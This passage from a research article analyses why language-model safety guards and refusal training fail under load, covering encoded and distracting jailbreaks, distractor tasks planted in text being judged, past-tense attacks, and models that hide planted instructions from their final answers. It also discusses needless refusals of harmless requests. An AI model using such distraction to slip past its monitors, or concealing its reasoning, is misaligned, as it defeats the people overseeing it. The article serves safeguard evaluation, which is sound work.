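They had expected a guard as capable as the target to stop much of the attack. Wei and colleagues had argued earlier that a safety mechanism must be at least as capable as the model it protects, because otherwise an attacker could use a code that only the target can read. The Sonnet guard met that condition but still let most attacks through, and it tripled the number of calls to the model.

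A separate check therefore failed under this load. This counts against the prediction but does not disprove it, because the guards still had to decode the conversation before judging it.

A fairer test would have one model decode the text and a separate guard judge the plain version. Overload and mismatched generalisation both predict that this guard would do well, since plain text is easy to read and familiar. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give a guard plainly worded conversations in which the main model has a difficult second task. That task would not make the guard's job harder, so overload predicts that the guard's advantage over the main model's own check would grow as the task got harder. Mismatched generalisation predicts that the advantage should stay about the same, as long as the tasks are of a familiar kind.

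Attackers may also be able to distract the safety guard. Zhang and colleagues asked reasoning models to choose the better of two answers and planted a distractor task in the text being judged. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70.5% to about 1% or less with every type of distractor task, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 85.0% to between 79.9% and 83.4%. The models were judging quality, not harm, but a safety guard reads the attacker's text in the same way. Fine-tuning on examples of such attacks improved resistance by more than 50 points in some cases, which suggests the weakness came at least partly from gaps in training.

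At each level of load, a developer needs to measure how many harmful requests a guard catches, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how often it can restate what the user asked. A low rate of successful attacks is hard to interpret without the last two measurements.

### A check that needs no deliberation should survive load

Some safety checks involve no written reasoning. A classifier can monitor a model's internal activity or assign the text a single score. Representation-level training builds the check into the model. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known version, circuit breakers, in 2024. This training redirects the internal states that lead to harmful output, so that the model fails to produce it.

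If load works by interrupting deliberation, quick checks of this kind should hold up better than deliberative alignment. Azizi and colleagues' looped models give this some support. Harm was still detectable inside one model after a single loop, and safety training at many depths kept another refusing. So a check can work quickly if training has prepared the model for it.

But a quick check still depends on information about the request's meaning. Blurring made Song and colleagues' probes detect harm later, and long harmless text made guardrails miss more harmful passages. Neither the probes nor text classification requires a chain of thought, so a check that needs no deliberation can still need capacity. The prediction therefore holds only for load that leaves the harmful meaning easy to detect.

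A check on the answer might avoid this problem. A model has to represent usable harmful instructions in some form to write them, so the check should have something to detect whenever an attack is about to succeed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm signal returned once the model began to write its answer, though only weakly for requests hidden in code. An answer written in a cipher might also produce internal states that a check trained on plain English would miss.

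The dedicated classifier that Gao tested caught nearly all harmful answers, but that doesn't settle how well such classifiers do under load.

The explanations predict different results for two safety checks trained on the same examples, one that deliberates and one that doesn't. If distraction is the cause, the deliberating check should lose more accuracy as a separate task gets harder. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, both checks should fail on inputs unlike the examples, though the deliberating check may do better because it can reason from a general policy to an unfamiliar case. If disguise is the cause, a quick check on the request should fail more often than a quick check on the answer. A developer could run both the deliberating and non-deliberating checks on the same requests at each difficulty level of the separate task and record whether the model still understood the requests.

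### Load should also reduce needless refusals

In people, distraction interrupts whichever response is dominant. For a harmless request that looks dangerous, a cautious model's dominant response may be to refuse, and load could then make the model more helpful. One of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained refused about 60% of such requests. Suppose that it would refuse only 10% of them if it didn't scrutinise them at all. Load that prevents half of its scrutiny would lower needless refusals to

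$$0.5\times60\%+0.5\times10\%=35\%.$$

Ma and colleagues' experiment with simulated tools comes close to testing this. GPT-5-Mini refused far fewer harmless tasks when it had to choose tools itself, a drop too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5's drop was smaller and could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused so few harmless tasks in either condition that their refusal rates could not have dropped much.

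Needless refusals declined under the heavier load, as predicted, at least in one model. The distraction hypothesis also requires the model to distinguish less sharply between harmful and harmless tasks. The table shows the difference between the refusal rates for these two kinds of task, in percentage points, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Tools supplied | Model chooses tools |
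| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 68.4 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60.2 | 66.0 |

The difference shrank by about half or more in Qwen and Gemini, which fits the distraction explanation. It grew slightly in GPT-5-Mini, which also had the clearest fall in needless refusals. Choosing its own tools seems to have made GPT-5-Mini less cautious without making it worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. Perhaps the list of supplied tools had made harmless tasks look more alarming.

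Azizi and colleagues' looped model did the opposite, refusing more harmless requests with one loop than at full depth. That need not contradict the prediction. The model usually answered harmless requests, so if less computation disrupts a model's usual response, running fewer loops could make it refuse more of them.

Encoded or blurred requests would be a poor test of the prediction, because mismatched generalisation and disguise would also reduce needless refusals. An unfamiliar format evades refusal training and hides alarming words from the model whether or not the request is harmful. Plainly worded requests with a separate task would again be a better test. For these, distraction predicts fewer needless refusals and a smaller gap between harmful and harmless requests.

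A drop in needless refusals under load is an improvement only if the model still refuses harmful requests as often as before. The same load could also be making it comply with more of those requests, which a developer who measured only helpfulness would not see.

### Finding the step that fails

A model trained by deliberative alignment has to recover the request, recall the right policy and apply it correctly. Since the chain of thought often shows each step, developers can do more than count refusals. Let $c$ be the probability that the model recovers the request, $r$ the probability that it then recalls the relevant policy, and $a$ the probability that it then applies the policy correctly and refuses. Leaving aside refusals for other reasons, the refusal rate for harmful requests is $c\,r\,a$, and the share of requests that the model understands but doesn't refuse is

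$$c\,(1-ra).$$

The figures below are invented, and assume that load mainly disrupts recall of the policy.

| Load | Recovers request | Recalls policy | Applies policy | Refuses | Understands but doesn't refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 3% |
| Moderate | 95% | 60% | 98% | 56% | 39% |
| Heavy | 20% | 55% | 97% | 11% | 9% |

The last column shows that moderate load is much more dangerous than heavy load, because under heavy load the model seldom identifies the user's request. Refusal rates alone would make heavy load look the most dangerous. Success rates alone would show the danger at moderate load but not its cause. If the model identified the request but never mentioned the policy, the developer could work on getting it to recall the policy. If it quoted the right policy and still complied with the request, as in the successful past-tense attacks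 on o1, more reminders of the policy might not help much.

A chain of thought isn't a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal from the model's state at the first reasoning token, before it had written anything about policy. Zhang and colleagues found models that followed planted instructions in their reasoning and concealed this in their final answers. Developers can check whether a written step matters by removing or replacing it and seeing whether the outcome changes. Yang, Meier and colleagues did this by deleting a model's reasoning, and found the model easier to push away from refusal. Repeating the test at several loads would show whether a model under heavier load stops writing about the policy, or still writes about it but no longer acts on it.
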